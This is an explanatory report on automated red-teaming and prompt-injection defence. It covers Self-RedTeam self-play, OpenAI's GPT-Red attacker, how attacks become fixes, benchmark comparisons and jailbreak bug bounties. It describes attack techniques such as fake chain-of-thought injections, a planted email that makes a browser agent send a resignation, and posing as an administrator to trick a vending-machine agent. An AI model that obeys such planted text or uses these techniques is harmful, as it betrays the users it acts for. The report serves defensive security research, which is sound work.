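GPT-4 Turbo never changed during those experiments, so an attack that worked early in training went on working. In self-play the target trains too. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, describe a system called Self-RedTeam, which they first released in 2025. The group, mostly at the University of Washington, used a single model for both roles. Each round has four steps:

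1. The model, as attacker, receives a plain request and rewrites it. Half of the requests are harmful, and it tries to make those look innocent. The other half are harmless, and it tries to make them look suspicious.
2. The same model, as defender, answers the rewritten request. In each role it can reason privately first, and the other role doesn't see that reasoning.
3. A judge decides whether the rewritten request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the answer was a refusal.
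4. Training updates the shared weights using the rewards for both roles.

The attacker earns reward when the defender gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless request. Without the second rule, the defender could win every round by refusing everything. The main part of the reward is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one side gains, the other loses.

The researchers also analyse an idealised version of the game, in which a reward model scores each answer from −1 to 1 and a flat refusal scores 0. They prove that no prompt can draw an answer that scores below 0 at a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. The defender can always refuse everything and score 0, so at equilibrium it must score at least 0 on average. If any prompt still drew an answer that scored below 0, the attacker could do better by sending only that prompt, and the game would not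 be at equilibrium.

The proof gives a reason to keep both sides learning, but it doesn't guarantee that any real model is safe. Training samples a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that reaching an exact equilibrium is hard in practice. In the proof, "safe" means only that the reward model scored the answer at 0 or above, so the guarantee is no more reliable than the reward model.

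In the experiments, self-play kept the attacker more varied. An attacker trained against a fixed target used one tactic for 86% of its attacks, while under self-play no tactic accounted for more than 30%. The defender improved more on some tests than on others. For the 14-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, PAIR's success rate fell from 21.8% to 10.8%. The success rate of an attack spread over several turns of conversation, which the training game did not include, fell only from 76% to 66%.

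The safety improvement of "up to 95%" claimed in the paper's abstract appears to come from a Llama model whose rate of harmful answers to undisguised requests fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. On a set of disguised requests, which are closer to what a determined attacker would send, the same model's rate was still 21.4% after training, down from 67.5%. Without an optional stage that preserved conversational quality, self-play took only 44–48% longer than training the defender on a fixed set of attacks.

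### Trying attacks in a simulator

Self-RedTeam's attacker gets one try at each request, while the attacker described in OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) can test its ideas before choosing one. Atlas is OpenAI's web browser, and it includes an agent that can click and type on the user's behalf. The attacker tries to find text that causes the agent reading it to carry out a harmful task, such as sending an email or making a bank transaction.

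The attacker proposes an injection and sends it to a simulator. The simulator runs the Atlas agent as if the agent had come across the text, then returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker can revise the injection and try again several times before committing to a final version. Reinforcement learning then trains the attacker on its successes and failures.

The record is especially useful for long tasks. If an injection is meant to make an agent complete 40 steps, a verdict of "failed" doesn't show whether the agent ignored the text, recognised it as an attack, or obeyed it until something went wrong at step 35. OpenAI gives its attacker model the agent's private reasoning, which the company doesn't disclose to outside users, and considers this an advantage over real attackers. This access makes attacks easier to find, but the attacks are still realistic because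 the final text is ordinary text that an outsider could plant.

In OpenAI's demonstration, the attacker put a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI also reported attacks that took tens or hundreds of steps, and strategies that had not appeared in its human red-teaming or in outside reports. OpenAI's post shows that the method can work, but it includes no success rates and no direct comparison with human attackers.

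### What GPT-Red can see and change

GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026 and keeps for internal use, combines self-play with this kind of repeated testing and uses far more computing power. Most of its training covers prompt injection, and the rest includes jailbreaks.

For indirect injections, Wallace and colleagues let GPT-Red change one tool output, or a small set of files, while another model is working. It might replace one search result or edit a market report the other model has downloaded. It can't change privileged material, such as the file where users of a coding agent keep their standing instructions. It usually sees the user's latest message and the original text it is about to change.

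GPT-Red can also query the defender a limited number of times. Wallace and colleagues call this black-box access, but GPT-Red gets more information than a customer would. It sees the defender's token probabilities and sometimes everything the defender did after reading the attack. It doesn't get the defender's weights.

GPT-Red queries the defender through a tool called *defender_model*. It writes an attack in a file and gives the tool the file's location. The tool inserts the attack at the designated point, runs the defender, and returns the results and feedback from judge models. GPT-Red can then edit the file and try again. It also has a terminal, so it can write programs that generate or test attacks.

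In one exercise, the defender had to report the first European car brand in a message, and GPT-Red had to make it report a different one. GPT-Red wrote a short program that sent five versions of an attack to the defender five times each. Four versions worked every time and the fifth worked once. GPT-Red submitted one of the reliable ones. In another exercise, it found a secret four-digit PIN by repeatedly narrowing down the possibilities. PAIR follows a search procedure fixed in advance, while GPT-Red can choose a different one for each problem.

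### The self-play loop

Training repeats seven steps:

1. The system chooses a task, with its conversation and files, and a defender model to carry it out.
2. It chooses where the attack will go, usually in the output of a tool, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as making the defender delete files or send a secret key to an outside server.
3. GPT-Red tests attacks on the defender and submits one. The system discards the test runs.
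4. The system checks that the attack followed the rules. If it didn't, GPT-Red gets no reward.
5. The system inserts the submitted attack and lets the defender continue its task from that point.
6. It calculates a reward for each side.
7. It uses the rewards to update both models.

The test runs don't count, so an attack that worked once by luck has to work again in step 5. This should favour reliable attacks.

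Wallace and colleagues studied how the attacker and defender affect each other in a smaller experiment on direct injections. The attacker's success rate rose when it found a new approach and dipped when the defender learned to resist that approach. Simple attempts to override the developer's instructions appeared early in training, and more elaborate attacks came later. Later versions of the attacker also did better against nearly all versions of the defender, old and new, so the attacker wasn't just losing old skills as it learned new ones.

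An attacker trained against a single defender often settled on one narrow class of attack, so OpenAI trained GPT-Red against many defenders with different strengths. In an early test with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on others, which suggests that GPT-Red had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses.

### Rewards and loopholes

For indirect injections, GPT-Red is rewarded when it achieves its goal with a valid attack. The defender is rewarded only if it ignores the attack and also finishes the user's task, so a failed attack doesn't guarantee the defender a reward.

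| Outcome | GPT-Red | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| A valid attack achieves its goal | Reward | No reward |
| The attack fails and the defender completes the user's task | No reward | Reward |
| The attack fails but the defender doesn't complete the task | No reward | No reward |

The last row matters because an agent that stops working whenever it reads something odd would be useless, even though it would be hard to hijack. Self-RedTeam deals with the same problem by rewarding its attacker for causing needless refusals. Under OpenAI's rule, GPT-Red earns no reward for disrupting the task unless sabotage is its assigned goal.

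Direct injections often have simpler, symmetrical rewards. The developer's message contains a rule that a program can check, such as never revealing a PIN. The attacker gets the reward if the defender breaks the rule, and the defender gets it otherwise. For jailbreaks, a judge scores how close the defender's answer comes to the most harmful answer possible. GPT-Red is rewarded for raising that score and the defender for lowering it.

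An attacker model trained to succeed will exploit loose rules, so programs and language models check each attack before it counts. These checks may require the attack to fit the format of the tool output it replaces, or to stay under a certain length. OpenAI added two checks for jailbreaks. One rejects an attack that already contains the forbidden information and only asks for something like a translation, because the answer would give the attacker no new information. The other rejects attacks that don't look like a plausible conversation with a user.

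Some loopholes remain. In one published example, the developer's message forbids symbols and pictograms, and the attacker asks for a reply in Chinese. The program that checks the rule counts the Chinese characters as a violation. That attack exposed a badly written rule more than a weakness in the defender. Wallace and colleagues say their attacker models commonly exploit ambiguous cases, so some attacks that count as successes in training will be of little use for fixing a model.

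### Turning ordinary tasks into attack exercises

Self-play on this scale needs a large number of situations where an attack could plausibly occur. OpenAI created them by converting tasks it already used to train agents for ordinary work. When an agent calls a tool, the system pauses the agent, lets GPT-Red edit a specified part of the tool's output, and then lets the agent continue. The original task still supplies the user's request and a way to check whether the agent completed it.

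The converted tasks include searching the web, reading email and calendars, calling developer-defined functions, and writing code. In some, the agent works from screenshots, and GPT-Red can change only a set area, such as an advertisement or a comment box. In others, GPT-Red uses OpenAI's image generator to replace a picture in a document. The replacement must keep the facts the user needs so that the defender can still complete the task. In one exercise, GPT-Red produced a realistic coffee-shop receipt that included a web address for stealing data.

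Whenever OpenAI builds exercises to teach its models a new skill, it can convert them into tasks for its attacker to practise attacks on that skill. The older academic systems lacked this way to expand their training. But the exercises cover only the skills and settings OpenAI has thought to train.

OpenAI started GPT-Red from the weights of GPT-5.5, its best model at the time. It used about as much computing power to train GPT-Red as it had used for the reinforcement learning of its recent GPT-5 production models. Wallace and colleagues call this the largest documented safety training run, but they give no figure for the computing power, so outsiders can't check the claim. The training also included some of OpenAI's ordinary training tasks, to keep GPT-Red good at following instructions and honest about its work.

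### Did GPT-Red find a new kind of attack?

OpenAI's main example of a newly discovered attack is the "fake chain of thought". A chain of thought is the private reasoning a model writes before it answers. The attack imitates that reasoning inside a web page or other outside text, so that the target treats the attacker's conclusion as one it has already reached. In MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026), a member of the OpenAI team compared the attack to telling someone that 1 + 1 = 3 and that they have already checked the answer.

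Wallace and colleagues describe the attack as "independently novel" when GPT-Red found it, and acknowledge that a separate research group discovered it at around the same time. People also appear to have used something similar in a public competition in late 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sorted the human attacks from that competition into 27 strategies. Fake chains of thought had the highest success rate, 4.3% of nearly 14,000 attempts. A language model assigned the labels, so these attacks may have been cruder than GPT-Red's. OpenAI gives no date for GPT-Red's discovery, so people may have found the idea first. The safest conclusion is that training led GPT-Red to an effective strategy without anyone showing it how, which is impressive even if the strategy wasn't new.

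### Testing GPT-Red against human attackers

OpenAI also used the competition for its best-known comparison of GPT-Red with human attackers. It replicated the competition's scenarios, which differed from GPT-Red's training tasks, and used GPT-5.1 as the target. When OpenAI announced GPT-Red in July 2026, it reported that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human attackers.

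The human competitors had plenty of chances to experiment. Dziemian and colleagues report that 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, whose names the organisers hid. That is an average of about 585 each, although the 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of the activity. Competitors could see how a model responded and revise their attack before submitting it for judgement, and the paper mentions no limit on attempts per person. But they divided their time among many models. GPT-5.1 joined only for the last part of the competition and received the fewest attempts.

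The 13% is probably the share of individual human attacks that worked, since OpenAI's paper calls its measure an average attack success rate. It can't be the share of the original scenarios in which at least one person broke GPT-5.1. After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues compiled a collection of successful attacks, with at most nine per model in each scenario. The collection includes 109 attacks on GPT-5.1, which must have come from at least 13 scenarios. GPT-5.1 took part in at most 37, so competitors broke it in at least 35% of them. If the 13% is the share of individual attacks, the test compared a typical human attack with the attack that GPT-Red chose after testing others. GPT-Red would still be well ahead of the typical competitor, but its lead over the competitors' best attacks would be smaller than 84 to 13.

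OpenAI also ran GPT-5.5, which it had not trained as an attacker, on the same scenarios. The comparison helps separate the effect of attacker training from the effect of being able to query the target.

| Attacker | Could test attacks on a target first | Specially trained to attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human competitors | Yes | No | 13% |
| GPT-5.5, writing a single attack | No | No | About the same as the humans |
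| GPT-5.5 with the query tool | Yes | No | Significantly better |
| GPT-Red with the query tool | Yes | Yes | 84% |

Part of GPT-Red's lead comes from the tool, which would have helped any capable model, and the rest comes from training. GPT-Red tended to use the tool more than GPT-5.5 did, but it also succeeded more often after the same number of calls. Comparing GPT-Red with GPT-5.5 when both have the tool is therefore the best measure of what OpenAI gained from the computing power it used for training. The comparison with people is a much looser measure.

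### Stealing data and fooling a vending machine

A smaller experiment better isolates the effect of training. OpenAI gave GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 the same ten data-theft tasks against its coding agent, Codex CLI, running on the small GPT-5.4 mini model. GPT-Red had not trained on these tasks or with the attack software, which let each attacker choose its next task and apply lessons from one task to another. OpenAI ran each attacker three times.

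GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red solved harder ones and needed fewer tokens overall. Since both had the same access, the difference must come mainly from training. But ten tasks and one small target model are not much evidence of how large the advantage is elsewhere.

OpenAI's most realistic test involved a vending machine in its office. An AI agent from Andon Labs ran the machine, talking to customers on Slack, setting prices and ordering stock. GPT-Red had to get the agent to do three things: cut the price of an expensive item to the minimum of $0.50, order a new item worth at least $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

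GPT-Red received a description of the system and practised on a simulation. It then attacked the real agent and achieved all three objectives by inventing details that made its message appear to come from a trusted administrator. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and new safeguards were still being tested in July 2026.

The experiment shows that an attack GPT-Red develops in a simulation can work on a real product. It is weaker evidence of what an outsider could do, because the simulation closely matched the real system and let GPT-Red see the agent's tool calls. An outsider would have to build a similar simulation or practise on the real system, where someone might notice.

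### What GPT-Red is less good at

Wallace and colleagues caution that the competition result doesn't show that GPT-Red is better than people in general. A person may come up with a situation or a class of attack that GPT-Red would miss. The competition couldn't test this because its organisers had already chosen each scenario, the harmful action and where the attack would go. Attackers only had to find text that worked, which is what GPT-Red is trained to do. In MIT Technology Review, Dylan Hunn, one of GPT-Red's creators, called it "extremely persistent about drilling down into an attack that it has discovered". Human red-teamers may be more useful earlier, when someone has to decide what is worth attacking.

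GPT-Red has also had less training on image-based attacks, multi-turn attacks, and jailbreaks that seek forbidden content. The published tests of its attacking ability cover only prompt injection. They don't measure its success rate on the kind of jailbreak that GCG, PAIR and TAP were built to find, so they don't show that GPT-Red has replaced those methods.

OpenAI plans to give future versions more training in these areas and more computing power. GPT-Red appears to be the latest attacker model the company has described in detail.

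## How does a discovered attack become a fix in a released model?

When an attacker model breaks its target, the developer has one piece of text that works, and a real attacker could easily reword it. Before release, the developer has to find other attacks that exploit the same weakness, change the model or the software around it, and retest the result.

### The Atlas update of December 2025

In December 2025, OpenAI reported that its trained attacker had found a new class of prompt injections against the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas, and that the company had responded with a security update. The update included a new version of the agent's model, which OpenAI had trained further against its best attacker, prioritizing attacks the agent still failed to resist. OpenAI had released this version to all Atlas users.

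The update also strengthened the safeguards around the model. In the record of a successful attack, developers can find weaknesses in these safeguards, such as the monitoring or the safety instructions that OpenAI puts in the agent's context, and they can often fix them without retraining anything. OpenAI added that it can copy techniques it sees outsiders using against its products and put them through the same process.

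OpenAI published no success rates from before or after the update, so the example shows that the company can turn an attack into a released fix, but not how much the fix helped. OpenAI also wrote that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved", and it kept advising users to take precautions such as staying logged out of accounts the agent doesn't need and reading its confirmation requests. Atlas is supposed to get the user's confirmation before it sends an email, so an attentive user might still have stopped the false resignation in OpenAI's demonstration.

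### From one attack to a class of attacks

Developers first rerun the attack to check that it really worked. Wallace and colleagues measured the success of each GPT-Red attack over several trials. When OpenAI reran the human attacks from the 2025 injection competition on GPT-5.6, the grader recorded one success, but a human check showed that this was an error.

The developer then has to work out what makes the attack succeed. In a fake chain of thought, for example, imitating the target's private reasoning matters more than the exact wording. OpenAI built a test set for this attack from many examples produced in a training run where an attacker had specialised in it. GPT-Red also responds well to sample attacks and general strategic guidance, so a developer can give it one successful attack and ask for more of the same kind.

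A developer who defines the class of attack too narrowly can make the model more vulnerable to other attacks. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites a case from the system card (the safety report a developer publishes with a model) for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. After Anthropic trained the model to recognise injections in tool results, early versions became more likely to obey instructions planted in text that a user had pasted into the chat. The model may have partly learned where attacks usually appear, and so treated other places as safe.

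### Retraining the model or changing what surrounds it

Safeguards outside the model sometimes reduce successful attacks more than retraining does. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, as a browser agent against an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment. Without safeguards outside the model, 8.0% of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic's older safeguards reduced this only to 7.6%, but a newer set reduced it to 1.4%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newer safeguards cut the rate from 13.8% to 1.9%, a larger reduction than switching to Opus 4.5 without them.

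Written instructions can help too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of office work with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, where an agent might make an unauthorised purchase or disclose private data. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6, caused an outcome like these in 18.8% of cases. When OpenAI gave it a policy on when to ask the user for approval, the rate fell to 8.0%. The policy made less difference to the newer GPT-6 Astra, which was already more careful, and its rate fell from 3.4% to 3.0%.

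Developers often respond to jailbreaks by changing classifiers. In its September 2026 account of preparing Astra for release, OpenAI wrote that automated red-teaming had found universal jailbreaks and that the company had improved its safeguards' coverage of them for GPT-5.6.

Safeguards outside the model can also make an agent worse at ordinary tasks. Damianakis and Psounis replayed injections that had worked on an open model, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B, with each of three published defences in place. Only 2.6% to 8.3% worked again, depending on the defence, though the injections had not been adapted to get around it. But the defences also lowered the agent's success at ordinary tasks by 18 to 32 percentage points, which few companies would accept in a product.

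Developers therefore check for over-refusal and lost capability before release. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 on general tasks and on legitimate requests that an overly cautious model might refuse. It reported in its GPT-Red announcement that normal capabilities were unaffected, but gave no figures. There is some reason to believe the claim, because self-play rewarded finishing the user's task.

### How OpenAI trained and tested GPT-5.6

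OpenAI trained GPT-Red first, then used it to write injections that GPT-5.6 encountered during reinforcement learning alongside its ordinary tasks. Earlier models had trained on attacks from GPT-Red's precursors. This began with GPT-5.2 according to the OpenAI paper by Wallace and colleagues, but with GPT-5.3 according to the company's announcement. GPT-5.1 came before both, and Wallace and colleagues use it as their baseline for direct injections.

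To test whether GPT-5.6 had learned anything general, they kept several kinds of material out of its training:

- They ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often each one worked against a defender model. GPT-5.6 trained on the weaker half, and they tested it on the stronger half.
- In each broad area of use, such as web search, they set aside one dataset with its own tasks and scenarios.
- They set aside the whole of agentic coding, in which an agent works with files, code repositories and other software tools.

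Holding out the stronger half of the attacks meant not training on what were probably the most useful ones. Every developer faces some version of this trade-off, because an attack used in training is no longer a fair test.

Wallace and colleagues also ran two exercises based on the 2025 competition. In one, GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 in a replica of the competition's scenarios and could query GPT-5.6 while working. In the other, they replayed the human competitors' attacks. The table gives all the results as the share of attacks that GPT-5.6 resisted.

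| Test | Source of the attacks | Share resisted by GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injections in held-out settings | GPT-Red | 99.95% of attempts |
| Replica of the 2025 competition | GPT-Red, able to query GPT-5.6 | More than 96% of attempts |
| Fake chains of thought | An attacker that specialised in them | 95.9% (GPT-5.1: 5.2%) |
| Stronger attacks, held-out datasets and agentic coding | GPT-Red | From just over 50% to 89%, depending on the test |
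| Attacks from the 2025 competition | People | 100%, after correcting the grading error |

### Why the results differ so much

The first figure is the best known, and OpenAI publicised it as a failure rate of 0.05%, or one successful attack in 2,000 attempts. In the held-out tests in the fourth row, the same model's failure rate was between 11% and almost 50%.

Much of the gap comes from how OpenAI chose the attacks. If an attacker makes 2,000 attempts and one succeeds, the model's failure rate is 0.05%. If testers then save that one attack and replay it, the failure rate may be close to 100%, although the model hasn't changed. OpenAI's stronger half shows a milder version of this effect, because it contains only attacks that had done well against a defender. The 0.05% for GPT-Red is an average over every attempt it made, including the poor ones.

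The 0.05% covers only direct injections. Indirect ones may be harder to resist, because the model has to use the relevant parts of a long web page or file while ignoring the planted instructions. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that, in OpenAI's August update to the GPT-5.6 system card, attacks that arrived through tools and outside content succeeded more often than attacks in the chat.

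Scoring may account for some of the remaining failures. Wallace and colleagues warn that labelling and grading errors sometimes make a perfect score impossible. If they also scored the agent tests the same way they reward defenders in training, some of the failures are unfinished tasks rather than successful attacks.

The replica of the competition gives the clearest comparison over time, because the attacker and the scenarios stay the same. GPT-Red succeeded 84% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 4% of the time against GPT-5.6. OpenAI ran this test without the safeguards that surround its products, so it expects real attackers to succeed less often. Resistance to fake chains of thought rose just as much, from 5.2% to 95.9%, but this is one known trick that OpenAI had specifically worked on. Both comparisons span several releases, during which OpenAI changed much else about its models,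 so they don't isolate the effect of training on GPT-Red's attacks.

### Does the defender need a trained attacker?

In a smaller experiment on direct injections, OpenAI found that a small GPT-5 defender improved fastest, and ended up most robust on held-out tests, when it faced an attacker that kept training through self-play. The other two attackers were a language model that never changed and the same kind of model with a tool for querying the defender. Having an ordinary model write the attacks could, however, save a great deal of computing power.

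The result makes sense, because an attacker that never changes is no longer useful for training once the defender can resist its attacks. But the tests probably favoured self-play. The paper describes six test sets of direct injections. Four contain only attacks from trained attackers, a fifth mixes several sources, and the sixth comes from people playing an online game called Tensor Trust. A defender that practised against a trained attacker would be better prepared for most of these sets. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that some of the test attacks resemble those produced by their training procedure.

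They also tried training the attacker against a fixed defender. This attacker was more prone to mode collapse, and what it learned worked mainly on that defender. Attacks from such an attacker would make a poor training set because they would mostly train the next model against its predecessor's particular weaknesses.

### Google's and Anthropic's versions of the process

Google DeepMind described a similar process more than a year before GPT-Red, in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The company reported continuously running a set of adaptive attacks against past, current and future versions of Gemini. Christopher Choquette-Choo and Milad Nasr, who co-wrote the paper, later worked on GPT-Red.

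Google's automated attacks in this period relied more on search than on large-scale training. *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes several of them. One adds random tokens to an injection and keeps them only if they raise the probability of success. Another adapts TAP, the branching search from 2023, to look for security failures instead of harmful text.

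Google DeepMind (2025) said, much as OpenAI did, that it automated the work because finding weaknesses by hand is too slow when models change quickly. It first tried several existing defences on Gemini 2.0. According to SecurityWeek, attacks that adapted to the defence had a higher success rate in 16 of 24 cases. Google then fine-tuned Gemini on realistic scenarios containing injections that its automated system had found, teaching it to ignore the planted instruction and carry out the user's request. SecurityWeek describes this as a cycle of continuous red-teaming and retraining for Gemini 2.5.

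Google now rewards the latest version of its red-teaming system for finding new ways to manipulate a model, not just new wordings. Damianakis and Psounis report this change, citing the safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, a model Google announced in September 2026. The same safety report shows that a smaller model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, resisted an adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios when the attacker had 150 attempts. The model resisted in only 36% when Google restricted the attacker to a single technique, in which planted text imitates a new turn in the conversation. The unrestricted attacker could also use that technique, but evidently didn't exploit it fully.

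Anthropic publishes less than OpenAI about how it trains attackers, but it reports results in more detail. Its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 breaks down attack success rates by product, number of attempts and whether safeguards were in place. VentureBeat reports that no attack succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even after 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical computer interface, the chance of a successful attack within 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

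By July 2026, Anthropic had reported no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. That title is too optimistic, because even if the scenarios were a random sample of what a browser agent encounters, a true failure rate of up to about 2.3% would be consistent with no successful attacks.

### Has the model only learned to resist its examiner?

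GPT-Red wrote the attacks that GPT-5.6 trained on and most of the attacks in OpenAI's tests, so a high score might mean only that GPT-5.6 has learned to recognise the kinds of attacks GPT-Red writes. The tests also favoured GPT-5.6 because GPT-Red had finished training before the final version of GPT-5.6 existed. GPT-Red could adapt by querying GPT-5.6 during a test, but it had not learned from thousands of earlier attempts what worked on that version.

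Research on smaller systems has found this kind of overfitting. Damianakis and Psounis cite a 2026 experiment by He and colleagues, who added attacks from a trained attacker to a model's adversarial training. Those attacks had clustered on two templates, and training on them raised the success rate of a different family of attacks from 25.7% to 30.7%. Damianakis and Psounis also describe SecAlign, which trained models on two simple types of injection. SecAlign's developers reported that these models resisted stronger attacks they hadn't been trained on, but other researchers later broke SecAlign's successor at least 95% of the time with attacks adapted to it.

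OpenAI's held-out tests answer part of the objection. GPT-5.6 resisted many of the stronger attacks it had never seen, so it can't simply have memorised attack texts. Nor can it have memorised only the settings, because it resisted attacks in datasets outside its training and in agentic coding. The human attacks show that its resistance extends to text GPT-Red didn't write. But people wrote those attacks in 2025 for other models, and nobody revised them when they failed against GPT-5.6. None of these tests used a different attacker that could adapt to the new model.

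OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra partly with attackers it had not used in training. One such attacker supplied half of the prompts in the fixed jailbreak tests. A separate test used held-out attackers that could converse with Astra and change strategy in response to its answers, and Astra passed a case only if it resisted every attempt. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models on both tests. However, these attackers also came from inside OpenAI and might miss some of the same attacks as GPT-Red.

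Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, provides a more independent check with its benchmark of indirect prompt injections. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the Opus 5 system card, in which Anthropic included benchmark results for several companies' models. Each figure is the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts.

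| Model | Developer | Chance of success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |

In Anthropic's table, GPT-5.6 Sol was barely better than GPT-5.5, even though OpenAI's tests had shown steady improvement from GPT-5.3 onwards. This result is the strongest evidence that OpenAI's internal tests overstated the progress in GPT-5.6. Anthropic had an interest in publishing a table that its own model led, but OpenAI's later figures for Sol on a Gray Swan benchmark are no more favourable. The result doesn't show that training on GPT-Red's attacks was useless, because GPT-5.5 had already been trained on attacks from GPT-Red's precursors. The benchmark may also include kinds of attack that GPT-Red had been trained on less.

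On 1,810 attacks that Gray Swan selected from its 2026 competitions, the chance that an attack would succeed within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for Astra. (Sol's score differs from the 20.0% in Anthropic's table, probably because the attacks or the settings differed.) Gray Swan tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, so retraining may not account for the whole improvement.

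The improvement on OpenAI's internal test was even larger. Resistance to GPT-Red's indirect injections rose from 96.23%, apparently Sol's score, to 99.79%, so the failure rate fell by a factor of about 18, compared with about three on Gray Swan's benchmark. The internal figures are averages per attempt, but this explains little of the difference between the two tests. If attempts were independent, the internal failure rates over 15 attempts would be about 44% for Sol and 3% for Astra, still a factor of 14.

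That calculation is rough, because repeated attempts at one scenario are not independent and the two tests use different attacks. Still, it suggests that Astra learned some defenses that help against any attacker and others that help mainly against GPT-Red. Outside attackers have also found other developers' models hard to break. When Damianakis and Psounis ran four adaptive attackers against Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, the most successful one succeeded in only 6 of 97 scenarios.

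Developers could answer the objection most directly by training a new attacker against the finished model before release and measuring how often it succeeds. OpenAI does something close to this, because each new attacker trains against earlier production models. But GPT-Red trained against GPT-5.5 only when that model was already OpenAI's best, so OpenAI used whatever this revealed about GPT-5.5's weaknesses to protect GPT-5.6.

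## How did bug bounties and public competitions become a standing source of attacks?

Developers' own attack software can miss failures, so they also pay outsiders to attack their models, mainly through bug bounties and public competitions. In a bug bounty, a company pays people who report failures that meet its rules. In a public competition, an organiser gives many people the same targets and shares out a prize fund.

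### Adapting the software bug bounty

Software companies ran bug bounties long before chat models existed. A company publishes which products outsiders may attack, the rules they must follow and the rewards. Someone who finds a flaw reports it privately, with the steps to reproduce it. The company repeats the steps, judges how serious the flaw is, pays the finder and repairs the code. Platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd often handle the reports.

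Paying a reward for each bug works for software because a flaw usually sits in one piece of code, the same steps trigger it nearly every time, and repairing the code removes it. Jailbreaks are harder to count. If a company paid for every prompt that drew a forbidden answer, someone could reword one trick many times and claim a reward for each version.

Developers pay mainly for jailbreaks that work on a whole set of questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that made GPT-5 answer all ten of the program's biology and chemistry questions, and $10,000 to the first team to do it with several prompts. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the top prize but cut the list to five questions, and it covered GPT-5.5 only in the desktop version of Codex. Both programs required the attack to start from a new chat and avoid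 triggering OpenAI's moderation.

The number of questions matters because a model's answers vary from one try to the next. If a prompt works on each question 80% of the time, independently, its chance of working on every question on the first pass is 33% with five questions and 11% with ten.

The same randomness makes reports hard to confirm. OpenAI's public safety bounty requires a reported prompt injection to work at least 50% of the time (OpenAI, 2026). If OpenAI ran each reported attack ten times, one that really works 40% of the time would still have about a 37% chance of meeting that threshold. The rule also excludes some attacks that could do real damage. An injection that works 1% of the time would hijack about 100 of every 10,000 agents that read the page containing it.

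An ordinary bug report is mostly harmless once the company has repaired the bug, but a successful biology jailbreak may produce instructions that stay dangerous even after the model is fixed. Anthropic therefore shows its test questions only to accepted participants, who must sign a non-disclosure agreement.

There is also no standard way to decide what a jailbreak is worth, as Anthropic noted when it opened a separate bounty for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic is working on a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. The scale would have four criteria: how much capability the attacker gains, how widely the gain applies, how easily someone could put the jailbreak to harmful use, and how easily others could discover it.

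### Anthropic's programme becomes permanent

Anthropic began with an invitation-only bounty for models it had already released. In summer 2024, it announced a round in which participants would attack a safeguard it had not yet deployed. It offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak in high-risk areas such as chemical and biological weapons.

In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) raised the maximum to $25,000 for another invitation-only round. Participants tested an unreleased version of its Constitutional Classifiers, which block help with such weapons, on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The round closed on 18 May. Four days later, Anthropic moved the participants to a new programme covering Claude Opus 4 and started accepting reports of universal jailbreaks found on social media and other public sites.

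Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), dated 16 March, describes an ongoing programme on HackerOne with four aims:

- to find universal jailbreaks in deployed systems
- to assess the safeguards continuously
- to test whether Anthropic's monitoring can detect weaknesses
- to give people one legitimate place to report jailbreaks that are already public

People still have to apply, but once Anthropic accepts them they can submit reports at any time. They get free access to a version of Claude that matches the company's most advanced model and the classifiers in use at the time. Outside attackers can therefore test a change to the classifiers soon after Anthropic makes it, without waiting for the next round. The monitoring test is fairly easy, though, because participants use accounts set up for the programme, and it would be harder to spot an attacker among millions of ordinary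 customers.

Anthropic now pays up to $35,000 per jailbreak and has narrowed the bounty's scope to biological threats. It pays more for harmful answers that are more detailed and accurate, and it alone decides what qualifies.

### OpenAI's separate bounty for agents

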